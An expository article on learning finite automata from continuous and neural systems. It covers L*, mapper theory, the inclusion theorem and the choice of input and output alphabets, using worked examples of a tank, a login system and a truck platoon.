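# Input and output alphabets for learning automata from continuous neural systems

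## What automata learning needs and what a continuous neural system provides

Automata learning is a family of methods for building a finite-state model of a black box, called the system under learning. A program called the learner feeds the system sequences of inputs, records the outputs and constructs a small state machine that reproduces them. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat et al., 2026) lists the internet protocol TCP, a biometric passport and an elevator controller among the systems modelled this way. These systems take discrete messages and commands as inputs. A neural network that simulates or controls a physical process takes and returns real numbers, so before learning can start, somebody has to decide which symbols will stand for which numbers, and a component called a mapper has to translate between them.

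### Mealy machines and the learning loop

The model is usually a Mealy machine, a state machine that produces one output symbol for each input symbol and moves to a next state. *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a tuple ⟨I, O, Q, q₀, δ, λ⟩, where I is the set of input symbols, O the set of output symbols, Q the set of states and q₀ the initial state. The function δ: Q × I → Q gives the next state, and λ: Q × I → O gives the output. Learning requires I, O and Q to be finite.

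A lamp with a push button has two inputs, *press* and *wait*, and two outputs, *lit* and *dark*, which describe the lamp after the input. It has two states. In either state, *press* switches the lamp to the other state and *wait* leaves it unchanged.

Most current learning algorithms descend from L*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. The original L* learned automata that accept or reject a string, and Shahbaz and Groz later adapted it to Mealy machines. L* uses two kinds of query. An output query resets the system, applies an input sequence and records the outputs. In the original, this was a membership query, answered yes or no. An equivalence query checks whether the current hypothesis is correct and returns either yes or a counterexample, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the system disagree. Angluin (1988), in *Queries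 and Concept Learning*, studied several other kinds, including subset and disjointness queries, but output and equivalence queries remain standard for black boxes.

For the lamp, L* fills in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, which is an input sequence that brings the lamp into some state. Each cell in that row holds the output the lamp produces when it then receives one more input.

| Prefix | then *press* | then *wait* |
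|---|---|---|
| (none) | lit | dark |
| press | dark | lit |
| wait | lit | dark |
| press, press | lit | dark |
| press, wait | dark | lit |

The learner starts with the first three rows. The row for *wait* matches the row for the empty prefix, so the learner provisionally treats them as one state. The row for *press* is different, so *press* must lead to a second state, because one state cannot give two different outputs to the same input. The learner then tries both inputs from the second state, which adds the last two rows. Both match rows already in the table. Every transition now leads to a known state, so the learner can build its hypothesis, which is correct for this lamp.

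Suppose instead that the bulb burns out on the fifth press. No cell in the table involves more than three presses, so the learner would arrive at the same two-state hypothesis and would need a test with five presses to discover the mistake. After such a counterexample, the learner extends the table and builds a larger hypothesis, repeating the loop until it finds no disagreement.

No one can answer the equivalence query for a real black box. In practice, as *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains, the queries about single sequences become tests on the system, and a systematic testing strategy replaces the equivalence query. This strategy is conclusive only under an assumed bound on the number of states. If the system may have r more states than the hypothesis, then in the worst case the tests must contain every input sequence of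 length r, which is kʳ sequences for k input symbols. The lamp that burns out has six states, four more than the hypothesis, which means 16 sequences with two inputs and 100 million with 100 inputs.

Building a hypothesis takes much less work than testing it. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) reports that *L#*, a more recent algorithm, needs O(k·n² + n·log m) output queries to learn a machine with n states from counterexamples of at most m symbols. Even so, according to *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026), a complete model of a large real-world system often can't be learned within a day, and large input alphabets are especially hard. Learners traditionally try every input in every state, including the many that make no sense there.

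### Active and passive learning

L* is an active method, in which the learner chooses the inputs. A passive learner has only recorded traces. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019) point out in *Model Learning* that if some behaviour is missing from the log, the model will be wrong and can be corrected only by collecting more traces from the system. Active learning requires a controllable interface and a great many runs, which Ayoughi and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle for physical systems.

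MELA is a passive learning tool. It builds a tree with one path for each recorded trace, then merges compatible states that share an output. It was used to learn models of a commercial intrusion detector for network routers and an aerospace autopilot benchmark, neither of which is a neural simulator. The division between passive and active learning is not strict. MELA generates additional runs when its model does badly on unseen ones, and Tappler and Muškardin (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, alternate between passive learning and sampling new trajectories. They learned models of LunarLander, CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, which are small hand-written physics simulations.

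There is less need to limit the number of runs with a neural simulator than with a laboratory machine, since anyone with the weights can run the simulator as often as the hardware allows.

### Three demands on the system

An L*-style active learner needs finite alphabets, a reliable reset, and a system that produces exactly one output sequence for each input sequence. Papers sometimes leave these requirements implicit, but *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) explicitly assumes that the system is deterministic, that a finite set of representative inputs can replace the full input domain, and that a reset precedes every query and test.

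Each demand follows from how the table works. The learner has to try every input after every prefix that it treats as a state, so with infinitely many inputs it never completes the first row. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) states that the algorithm performs badly or does not terminate on real-valued signals. The reset keeps queries independent. Without it, the cell for *press* would depend on the state in which the previous query left the lamp. A passive learner doesn't need a reset on command, but its traces must still begin in a common initial state. Each cell holds only one output, so if the same sequence gives *lit* on one run and *dark* on the next, comparing rows no longer tells states apart. A system that always gives the same outputs for the same input sequence is called behaviour-deterministic.

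### The tank example

A tank is a very simple continuous system that does not meet one of these requirements. Its level x starts at 0, and each step adds an input u between 0 and 1. The output is "full" if x ≥ 1 and "not full" otherwise. Emptying the tank resets it, the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and there are only two output symbols, but the input can take infinitely many values.

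The tank also has infinitely many distinguishable states. For any two levels x < y < 1, adding u = 1 − y fills the tank from level y but not from level x, so the two levels are different states. Therefore, no finite Mealy machine reproduces the tank for all values of u.

If u can only be 0 or 0.5, three states remain: level 0, level 0.5, and full. If u can only be 0 or 0.01, there are 101. The choice of input values therefore also determines the size of the automaton, and an automaton for 0 and 0.5 has no transition for u = 0.3. A symbol can instead stand for a range, such as every u from 0.4 to 0.6, but then two such steps may or may not fill the tank, so a deterministic system looks nondeterministic.

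### What a neural dynamics model offers instead

A neural dynamics model, or world model, is a network that predicts what an environment will do next, given an action. A well-known design is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. When it predicts without seeing new observations, one step consists of three operations:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
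- zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
- xₜ ~ p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here a is the action, x the predicted observation, and h a recurrent state that carries the memory of earlier steps. The sign ~ means the model draws a value at random from a distribution. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the deterministic state h provides structure over time, and the stochastic latent variable z represents uncertainty.

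The hidden state is not itself an obstacle, since a learner never sees the states of any black box. But h is a vector of real numbers and, like the level of the tank, may take infinitely many distinguishable values. The model is easy to reset, more so than most physical equipment. Hafner and colleagues show predictions in which the model receives five images as context and then a sequence of actions for the next 45 frames. Supplying the same five images again returns such a model to the same starting point, apart from the random draws.

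Those draws break the requirement that each input sequence have a single output sequence, and more training will not remove them. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the distributions for z to keep training stable, so they can never become deterministic. An experimenter can fix the random seed so that each input sequence again has one output sequence, but the automaton then describes the model only under that seed.

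A large world model's inputs and outputs are further from finite alphabets than the tank's. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. Each action has between 1 and 16 real-valued dimensions, and each observation is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Allowing only three values in each of 16 action dimensions would give an input alphabet of 3¹⁶ symbols, or about 43 million, compared with the six that Aichernig and colleagues used.

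### Why anyone would want the automaton

A computer can check a finite machine exhaustively. A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of such a machine to test whether it meets a requirement, usually written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when events happen. The tank with inputs 0 and 0.01 has 101 states and 202 transitions, and checking these covers input sequences of every length. A network with a continuous state has no finite list of states to check. Aichernig and colleagues note that most verification problems are undecidable for hybrid systems, which mix discrete and continuous behaviour, so no algorithm can settle all cases.

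Ayoughi and colleagues checked whether their intrusion detector moves from safe to warning and then to alert when an attack begins. They also used the learned machine to examine two intermediate states that the written requirements did not cover. Tappler and Muškardin computed a control policy for LunarLander from a learned probabilistic model, and it earned rewards similar to or higher than those of deep reinforcement learning policies. A finite model can therefore keep the information needed for control, at least on a benchmark whose observations are short vectors.

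The model checker's findings apply to the learned automaton and may not hold for the system. If it finds a violation, one can replay the input sequence on the system. If the violation recurs, the fault is real. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample that improves the hypothesis. Peled and colleagues pioneered this procedure, called black-box checking. If the model checker finds no violation, the assurance is only as good as the tests used to answer the equivalence query.

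### What carries over from physical simulators

The learner handles nothing but input and output sequences, so the algorithm is the same whether differential equations or network weights produce them. This is why work on classical simulators is relevant here at all. Aichernig and colleagues learned automata from a simulation of two remote-controlled trucks driving in a platoon, written in the engineering tool Simulink. They sampled exactly one output for each input, which was enough to treat the simulation as a Mealy machine, and the same wrapper would fit around a neural simulator with a reset. (A recurrent neural network does appear in their study, but they trained it afterwards, on data from tests that the automaton had guided. It was not the system under learning.)

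A neural simulator lacks some of the properties that made the trucks tractable. The trucks' output symbols depended on two named quantities, the distance between the trucks and the speed of the leader. An image has no coordinate for distance, so another function has to extract it, and that function can be wrong. A neural simulator also samples latent variables, so repeated runs on the same input can differ, unlike those of an ordinary simulation without random terms.

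The hardest problem may be that a network's outputs are unreliable far from its training data. An active learner tries every input in every state, including combinations that no sensible operator would produce and that the training data may lack. Hansen and Wang found that errors concentrate in regions the training data covers thinly. Sometimes the model's prediction barely depends on the action, so two inputs with different effects in reality would lead to the same state in the automaton. Sometimes the model predicts an event that does not happen in the real game, such as the ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong, and the automaton would gain a transition that the game does not have. The learner would have made no mistake in either case, because it is learning the network rather than the game.

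The effect can be large. On ten tasks absent from training, the model's predicted frames were about 12 decibels worse, on a standard measure of image fidelity, than repeating the last frame it saw. After further training on 50 trajectories per task from human players, they were almost 4 decibels better than that baseline. Long queries are affected most, because each prediction feeds the next and errors accumulate, as *MEND* (2026) explains for latent world models generally. This is a problem for a learner that can reach some states only through long input sequences. Hansen and Wang measured warning signals, including how much predictions from different random seeds disagree, and found a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with rollout quality. They did not try automata learning, but a learner could use such a signal to set aside the least reliable answers.

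## The mapper: definition and guarantees

Researchers used mappers before anyone had a theory of them. To learn how botnets (networks of hijacked computers) receive commands, Dawn Song and colleagues placed an emulator between the learner and the botnet's servers. The emulator turned each symbol from the learner into a valid network message and each reply back into a symbol. *Generating Models of Infinite-State Communication Protocols using Regular Inference with Abstraction* (Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen, 2010) formally defined this kind of component. *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, 2012) restated the definition in a slightly more general form.

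The learned systems were software, mostly communication protocols. The model of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls, has 29 states, 3,741 transitions and 17 variables. Although none of the systems was a neural network, the definitions don't depend on the type of data, so they apply to real numbers unchanged.

### The definition

A mapper is a tuple ⟨I, O, R, r₀, δ, X, Y, α⟩:

- I and O are the sets of concrete inputs and outputs. Both may be infinite.
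- X and Y are the sets of abstract input and output symbols. Both must be finite.
- R is a set of mapper states, possibly infinite, and r₀ is the initial one.
- δ: R × (I ∪ O) → R updates the mapper state after each concrete input and each concrete output.
- α: R × (I ∪ O) → X ∪ Y is the abstraction function, which the 2012 paper calls *abstr*. It assigns an input symbol to each concrete input and an output symbol to each concrete output.

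The abstraction is history-dependent because α depends on the mapper state, so the same number can get different symbols at different times. In any one mapper state, though, each concrete value has exactly one symbol.

For the tank, suppose that the concrete output is the level x itself, that the mapper compares x with 1, and that the only possible inputs are 0 and 0.25. Then I = {0, 0.25}, and O is the set of non-negative real numbers. The input symbols are *hold* for 0 and *add* for 0.25. The output symbols are *full* for x ≥ 1 and *not full* for x < 1. This mapper needs no memory, so R has a single element.

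In the 2015 journal version of the original paper, Aarts, Jonsson, Uijen and colleagues distinguish the mapper from an adapter, which translates concrete symbols into the physical events that the system accepts. Their adapter does no abstraction and keeps no history. For a neural simulator, the mapper would translate *add* into 0.25, and the adapter would write that number into the network's input array.

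### What the mapper does with a query

An output query reaches the mapper as a reset followed by one abstract input symbol at a time. The mapper handles each part as follows:

1. **Reset.** The mapper returns to r₀ and passes the reset on to the system.
2. **Input symbol.** In state r, on receiving the symbol a, the mapper picks some concrete input i with α(r, i) = a. It sends i to the system and moves to state r′ = δ(r, i). If no such i exists, it returns the special output ⊥, meaning "undefined", and nothing reaches the system.
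3. **Output.** When the system answers with a concrete output o, the mapper sends α(r′, o) to the learner and moves to δ(r′, o).

With the tank, the query *add, add, hold, add, add* runs like this:

| Symbol from learner | Value sent to tank | Level returned | Symbol sent to learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *add* | 0.25 | 0.25 | *not full* |
| *add* | 0.25 | 0.5 | *not full* |
| *hold* | 0 | 0.5 | *not full* |
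| *add* | 0.25 | 0.75 | *not full* |
| *add* | 0.25 | 1 | *full* |

The learner sees only the first and last columns.

To check whether a hypothesis H is correct, Aarts and colleagues use an inclusion query instead of an equivalence query. An observation is a pair of an input sequence and an output sequence of the same length, and M₁ ≤ M₂ means that every observation of M₁ is also an observation of M₂. The mapper answers yes if H allows every observation the learner could make through the mapper. Otherwise it returns an observation that H does not allow.

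When H is behaviour-deterministic, the inclusion query and the equivalence query always have the same answer. H allows only one output sequence for each input sequence, and the system produces at least one. If inclusion holds, the system must therefore produce exactly the sequence that H allows.

### Abstracting a system and concretizing a hypothesis

The machine that the learner faces is called α(M), the abstraction of the system M. (α stands both for the function on single values and for this operation on whole machines.) A state of α(M) is a pair (q, r) of a system state and a mapper state. It has a transition with input symbol a and output symbol b whenever some concrete input i and output o satisfy all of these conditions:

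- the system can move from q to q′ with input i and output o;
- the mapper assigns a to i and b to o;
- the mapper moves from r to r″ while processing i and then o.

The transition leads to (q′, r″). If no concrete input matches a, the machine stays where it is and outputs ⊥.

The tank has infinitely many levels even with these two inputs, because *add* can keep raising the level past 1. Once the level has reached 1, every later output is *full*, so the learner cannot tell levels of 1 or more apart. α(M) therefore behaves like a machine with five states, for the levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and "1 or more". L* can learn this machine as its hypothesis H.

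The concretization γ(H) turns H back into a machine over real numbers. Its states are pairs (r, h) of a mapper state and a hypothesis state. It can produce a concrete output o for a concrete input i whenever H can produce the symbol for o given the symbol for i. γ(H) therefore allows every concrete output that has the right symbol. For example, after one input of 0.25, the tank's level is 0.25, but H contains only the symbol *not full*, so γ(H) allows any level from 0 up to but not including 1.

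### The inclusion theorem

The main result connects the two operations:

**If α(M) ≤ H, then M ≤ γ(H).**

If the hypothesis includes everything the learner could observe through the mapper, then its concretization includes everything the real system does.

The proof starts with an arbitrary run of M, with inputs i₁, …, iₙ and outputs o₁, …, oₙ. The mapper processes these values in order. Because it is deterministic, it passes through exactly one sequence of states and assigns each iₖ a symbol aₖ and each oₖ a symbol bₖ. By the definition of α(M), the abstract inputs a₁, …, aₙ with outputs b₁, …, bₙ form an observation of α(M). By assumption, H has this observation too, so H has a run with the same symbols. By the definition of γ(H), pairing the mapper's states with the states along that run of H gives a run of γ(H) with the original inputs and outputs. Since the run of M was arbitrary, every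 observation of M is an observation of γ(H).

The proof doesn't assume that M or H is deterministic, so the theorem also holds for a world model that samples its latent variables. However, L* cannot learn such a model without a fixed seed.

The theorem implies that safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, carry over from γ(H) to M. Every run of M is also a run of γ(H), so if no run of γ(H) contains the bad event, no run of M does either. When the property mentions only abstract symbols, a model checker can work directly on the finite machine H. For example, no sequence with three or fewer *add* symbols produces *full* in the tank's automaton, so three additions of 0.25, with any number of zeros in between, never bring the tank to level 1.

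The transfer works in one direction only. γ(H) is an over-approximation, so it may contain runs that M doesn't have. For example, γ(H) allows the level to drop from 0.9 to 0.1 in a single step, which the tank can never do. A violation found in γ(H) may therefore be spurious, as in black-box checking. Showing that γ(H) can do something also doesn't prove that the system can.

In *Action Codes*, Vaandrager and Wißmann (2023) prove a two-way version for a related setting, in which an abstract symbol stands for a sequence of concrete actions instead of a set of values. There, H covers α(M) if and only if γ(H) covers M. This makes α(M) the tightest abstract model, because any abstract model whose concretization covers M must also cover α(M). They checked almost all their proofs with the proof assistant Coq.

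### Why a threshold gives back a range

Aarts and colleagues call a mapper output-predicting if, in each mapper state, no two concrete outputs share a symbol. The symbol and the mapper state together then determine the concrete output. If H is also deterministic, then γ(H) is deterministic and the inclusion M ≤ γ(H) becomes an equality of behaviour, so the learner has effectively recovered the system itself despite the abstraction.

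A threshold mapper on a real-valued output is never output-predicting. The symbol *not full* covers every number from 0 to just below 1, and no rule can recover 0.25 from it. Adding more thresholds narrows the range without ever reducing it to a point, since finitely many symbols cannot name infinitely many numbers one by one. (A computer does have only finitely many numbers, but a 32-bit format has about four billion of them, far too many for an alphabet.)

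This limits what one can prove about the tank:

| Property | True of the tank? | True of γ(H)? |
|---|---|---|
| Three additions never bring the level to 1 | yes | yes |
| The level never falls | yes | no |
| Five additions never bring the level above 1.25 | yes | no |

The last property fails in γ(H) because *full* covers every level from 1 upwards, so γ(H) allows a level of 40 after five additions. The positions of the thresholds determine which properties still hold in γ(H), so someone who cares about the level 1.25 needs a threshold there.

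Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager write in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata* that the main 2010 result applied only to output-predicting mappers. That result would have been useless for almost any system with continuous outputs. Replacing equivalence with inclusion extended it to what they call forgetful abstractions. These abstractions, which include thresholds, lose information and over-approximate the system.

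A mapper can partly avoid this problem. The mapper in the 2012 paper's tool is not strictly output-predicting either, since infinitely many concrete outputs share one symbol for "none of the known values". The systems that the tool handles never produce those outputs, so the learned machine never contains the symbol and its concretization is still deterministic. One could try the same with the tank by having the mapper add up the inputs and report *as predicted* whenever the level equals the total. γ(H) would then give exact levels, but writing that mapper requires already knowing the tank's equation.

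### Inclusion has to hold, and testing only samples it

The theorem assumes that α(M) ≤ H. For a black box, tests can only approximate a check of this condition, as with equivalence queries. A mapper makes the check less complete, because each abstract test sequence can stand for many concrete ones and a test tries only one of them.

Suppose that *add* stands for any input from 0.25 to 0.35, and that the mapper always sends 0.25 as the representative. The learner arrives at the same five-state hypothesis as before, and no number of tests will contradict it. Yet three inputs of 0.35 bring the level to 1.05, so the inclusion and the conclusion that three additions are safe are both false. In their paper on interface automata, Aarts and colleagues warn that if the mapper always picks the same concrete action, the tests may reveal no problem even though the hypothesis is wrong.

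The 2012 tool therefore picks concrete inputs at random during testing, although Aarts and colleagues say more research is needed on whether this is a good approach. In the tank example, if the mapper draws each input uniformly between 0.25 and 0.35, a test with three additions exposes the error with probability 1/48. If the range ends at 0.34, the error is still there, but the probability falls to about 1/547. The smaller the set of inputs that triggers an error, the longer random testing takes to find it, and this set can be very small when there are many input dimensions.

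Another option is to test γ(H) against M directly. Aarts and colleagues prefer this because it makes one component responsible for choosing test inputs. When the learner chooses the symbols and the mapper chooses their numerical values, neither is responsible for covering the input space. A tester that works with γ(H) has access to the concrete range and can test its endpoints, which would expose the error in the tank at once. Aarts and colleagues also prove that, under a technical condition, if the system conforms to γ(H), then its abstraction conforms to H, so the result of concrete testing also applies to the abstract model.

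When the source code is available, inclusion can be proved. In *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata for Reactive Programs via Dynamic Symbolic Mapper*, Kim and Choi (2026) use a software model checker to prove that the learned automaton includes every behaviour of the program. They tested their tool on 120 C programs, including embedded controllers and code derived from Simulink models. With a limit of three hours per program, it learned automata with this proof for 100 programs, against 68 for the best earlier method. A neural network with known weights can also be inspected, but these programs are far simpler than a large world model. Kim and Choi report that the earlier method slows down badly as the number of variables and the size of their domains grow, which is discouraging for networks with thousands of real-valued inputs.

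### The theorem covers only the mapper's own inputs

A proof of inclusion applies only to inputs in I. In the original tank example, I = {0, 0.25}, so M is the tank restricted to those two inputs. The guarantee therefore does not cover an input of 0.3.

If each symbol has one fixed value, the guarantee covers only those values. This is easy to overlook when the symbols have names such as *add* or *brake gently*, which suggest a range of actions. The limit matters most when the system being learned is a controller, because its inputs are sensor readings, and a real-valued reading will almost never exactly equal one of the fixed values. A safety property proved for ten fixed readings therefore covers practically none of the situations the controller will meet.

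An extra argument can sometimes extend the guarantee. Adding less water never fills the tank sooner, so if three additions of 0.25 are safe, three additions of any smaller amounts are also safe. This argument requires knowing that the level rises with the input. Neural networks are not generally monotonic in this way, and a black-box learner could not confirm monotonicity from finitely many tests.

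A similar restriction applies when a symbol stands for a sequence of inputs, such as holding a throttle in one position for ten steps. In one case that Vaandrager and Wißmann cite, a learner for smartcard readers used a single symbol for a USB command, a four-digit PIN and an OK command. This speeds up learning and shrinks the model. But the abstract model doesn't describe what happens if the sequence stops partway, so their γ allows any behaviour at those intermediate points.

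If each symbol covers a range of inputs, the alphabet I can contain every input of interest. However, even a deterministic system can then return different outputs to L* for the same sequence of input symbols, as the tank did with inputs from 0.4 to 0.6. For some systems, a mapper with memory avoids this.

### When a mapper needs memory

Aarts and colleagues use a login system as their running example. A user registers once with a name and a password, both natural numbers, and can then log in with the same pair and log out. The inputs are Register(i, p), Login(i, p) and Logout, and the outputs are OK and NOK.

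No memoryless mapper with finitely many symbols can make this system behaviour-deterministic. There are infinitely many pairs of name and password, so two different pairs must share the same login symbol. If the first pair is registered and then used to log in, the system outputs OK. If the second pair is used to log in instead, the system outputs NOK. The learner sent the same two symbols in both cases but received different outputs.

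The mapper stores the registered pair. Its state starts as (⊥, ⊥), meaning that nobody has registered, and changes only at the first Register input, when it becomes (i, p). The mapper then translates a login attempt into *CLogin* (correct) if the pair matches the stored one, and into *WLogin* (wrong) otherwise. With *Register* and *Logout*, this makes four input symbols for an infinite set of concrete inputs. If the learner tries *CLogin* before anyone has registered, no concrete input fits, and the mapper returns ⊥.

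The system is behaviour-deterministic when viewed through this mapper, and the learner only has to determine whether the user is unregistered, logged out or logged in. The mapper leaves the outputs unchanged, so it is also output-predicting, and γ(H) has exactly the same behaviour as the original infinite system.

The memory has to contain the right things. If users can change their password while logged in, as in an example from the interface automata paper, the mapper must also keep track of whether the user is logged in, since otherwise it cannot tell whether a change took effect. Remembering everything is no solution either. A generic mapper that compares every login parameter with the first and last values of all the others needs more than 160 input symbols, and the learning software of the time slowed down severely above 20. (The 2012 paper's refinement algorithm found a version with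 seven.)

Memory can do the same for the tank. Let I be the whole interval from 0 to 1, and let the mapper keep the running total r of all inputs so far. It translates an input u into *enough* if r + u ≥ 1 and into *too little* otherwise. From any level below 1, an input fills the tank exactly when the mapper translates it into *enough*. Once the tank is full, every further input counts as *enough*. So α(M) has two states and is behaviour-deterministic, and the guarantee now covers every input between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no finite machine reproduces the tank for all inputs, because γ(H) includes the mapper's memory, which has infinitely many possible values.

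The drawback is that the mapper now contains all the physics, leaving almost nothing in the learned automaton. Aarts, Jonsson and colleagues note that the abstraction for a black box must be supplied from outside, based on knowledge of how the system handles its data. That knowledge is easy to get for a login system. For a neural simulator, however, a rule like r + u ≥ 1 would already be a usable formula for the network's behaviour, so anyone who had one would have little need to learn an automaton.

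## Setting input and output symbols by hand

Someone who knows roughly what the system does can write a mapper without including the physics. They can pick a handful of inputs, divide the outputs into a few ranges and let the learning algorithm infer the dynamics. Aichernig and colleagues did this for their two trucks, and most of the choices they faced also arise with a neural simulator.

### The trucks and their symbols

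The system under learning was a Simulink model of a leader and a follower, based on small remote-controlled trucks at Graz University of Technology. The follower's controller adjusts its speed to keep a suitable distance. The only input a test controls is the leader's acceleration, between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s². The observable outputs are the distance between the trucks, both speeds and the leader's direction.

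Each input symbol stands for an acceleration together with a duration, counted in steps of 250 milliseconds:

| Input symbol | Leader's acceleration | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| *fast-acc* | 1.5 m/s² | 2 steps (0.5 s) |
| *slow-acc* | 0.7 m/s² | 2 steps (0.5 s) |
| *const* | 0 | 2 steps (0.5 s) |
| *const-long* | 0 | 8 steps (2 s) |
| *brake* | −0.7 m/s² | 2 steps (0.5 s) |
| *hard-brake* | −1.5 m/s² | 2 steps (0.5 s) |

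The test driver reads the variables once per input, whatever its length, half a step before the next input begins, and the mapper translates this reading into a symbol. If the leader's speed is negative, the symbol is *reverse*. Otherwise, the symbol depends only on the distance, which the mapper divides into seven ranges, so there are eight output symbols in total. The lowest range, below 0.43 m, is *crash*, because 0.43 m is the length of a truck.

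*Reverse* and *crash* also latch. Once the mapper has returned either symbol, it ignores all later readings and repeats that symbol until the next reset, so it only has to store one symbol. In the automaton, this creates a trap state, which no input can leave. Aichernig and colleagues assumed that platoons don't drive backwards, and they were interested only in what leads up to a crash. Latching keeps the learner from using tests on what happens afterwards, but the automaton then cannot describe a recovery.

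### A run that stopped early

Aichernig and colleagues used a learning algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani, which needs fewer output queries per hypothesis than L* and so reaches the testing phase more often. They ran about 260,000 tests in 841 rounds, each ending with a new hypothesis and a search for a counterexample. The tests produced 2,841 collisions, and the last hypothesis had 6,011 states.

That hypothesis was incomplete. The state space was too large to learn in full, so Aichernig and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of tests, although more tests could have revealed more errors. They didn't need an accurate automaton, because they wanted it mainly as a record of which situations they had already explored.

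The system has only eight output symbols but needs thousands of states, because the leader's speed behaves much like the level of the tank. Suppose the speed is the running total of the commanded accelerations. Each *fast-acc* adds 0.75 m/s and each *brake* removes 0.35 m/s, so a *fast-acc* followed by two *brake* inputs leaves the leader 0.05 m/s faster than before. The two speeds are different states because, if no crash comes first, some series of inputs makes the slower leader reverse but the faster one only stop. Without a speed limit, there would be infinitely many such states, even before counting the distance and the follower's speed.

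The alphabet originally had five inputs. Aichernig and colleagues added a sixth, *const-long*, after they examined the learned automata by hand and noticed that collisions were more likely when the trucks had driven at constant speed for several steps. The new symbol makes the leader drive for two seconds exactly as it would after four *const* inputs in a row, but random tests include it much more often. A random test picks *const-long* with probability 1/6, whereas with the original five symbols it picked *const* four times in a row with probability 1/625. A redundant symbol can therefore be worth adding if it shortens an important sequence.

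The neural network came last. Aichernig and colleagues used the automaton to generate new tests, ran them on the Simulink model and recorded the real-valued signals. They then trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, to predict both speeds and the distance. To evaluate it, they checked whether it correctly predicted a crash in 86,800 new sequences, of which about 20% contained one:

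| Source of the training sequences | Number of sequences | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 200,000 | 7.23% |
| Tests run during automata learning | 200,000 | 2.77% |
| Tests covering the automaton's transitions | 1,000 | 6.16% |
| Tests steered towards a crash | 500 | 5.22% |
| Tests steered towards a crash | 5,000 | 2.55% |

The evaluation sequences came from the same generator as the crash-steered training tests, which favours the networks in the last two rows. But the tests that only covered transitions had no such advantage, and 1,000 of them still did better than 200,000 random sequences. The unfinished automaton was therefore a useful guide to the Simulink model's behaviour.

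### Choosing inputs and durations

A common choice is to use the extreme values of each input. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga does this for a Simulink model of an automatic transmission. The throttle is either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325, which gives four input symbols. Extremes are a sensible place to look for violations, but Waga points out that a tool using intermediate values might find violations that these four symbols cannot produce.

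One of the four symbols combines full throttle with full braking, which may never occur in recordings of ordinary driving. With a neural simulator, choosing combinations that occur in the training data is therefore safer than combining the extremes of every variable.

Each additional input symbol also enlarges the learner's table. In *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) describe a table with one set of rows for the states and another for every one-symbol continuation of those rows. With n states, k inputs and one row per state, the table has 1 + nk rows, because every state row except the empty prefix is also a continuation of another. The lamp has two states and two inputs, so its table has five rows. The table also starts with one column per input, which gives it at least k(1 + nk) cells. For a fixed number of states,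 doubling the alphabet roughly quadruples the table.

For 6,011 states and six inputs, the table needs at least 216,402 cells. If Aichernig and colleagues had combined all five accelerations with both durations, they would have had ten inputs and at least 601,110 cells. Their algorithm uses a tree instead of a table and needs fewer queries, but it must still try every input in every state. The increase is often larger, because new inputs also tend to reach new states. Combining every value of every variable with every duration is therefore rarely practical. It is better to give a longer duration only to the input for which it matters, as they did.

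The duration also determines how much detail the automaton contains. Suppose the tank's only inputs are *hold*, which adds nothing, and *pour*, which adds 0.25 in each of four steps. One *pour* fills the tank, so the automaton has two states instead of five. It is easier to learn, but it cannot show that three steps of pouring are still safe. Shorter inputs preserve such details but require longer sequences and more states. A long input can also hide an event that begins and ends between two readings.

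Another difficulty is that a neural simulator's training data may contain few long stretches of a single action, because drivers and control policies adjust their actions frequently. In the platooning study, the network's training sequences lasted 256 steps, or 64 seconds, and Aichernig and colleagues filled up shorter tests by letting the leader continue with zero acceleration. The training data therefore included plenty of driving at constant speed, but probably little prolonged acceleration. In their random tests, the probability that ten given inputs in a row are all *fast-acc* is about one in 60 million.

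Ten *fast-acc* inputs in a row last only five seconds and raise the leader's speed by 7.5 m/s. A learner building an automaton from this network could easily try that sequence, since each input leads to a new speed and possibly to a new state. By the end, the network might be far outside its training data.

Using only short inputs doesn't solve this, because the learner can repeat them. The mapper would have to count how long the current action has lasted and return ⊥ ("undefined") once that exceeds what the training data supports. The automaton would be somewhat larger, since it would have to reproduce the count, but it would also show where the network's predictions stop being trustworthy.

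### Taking output ranges from a requirement

The crash threshold in the platooning study comes from the length of a truck. Other outputs may have no such natural boundary, and their thresholds can come from the requirements that the automaton will later help to check.

Waga writes these requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how real-valued signals change over time. Its formulas are built from inequalities such as v < 100, where v is the vehicle's speed, and operators such as "always", "until" and "at the next step". The mapper checks which inequalities each output satisfies and gives two outputs the same symbol exactly when they satisfy the same ones. This is the coarsest division of the outputs that still determines which inequalities hold.

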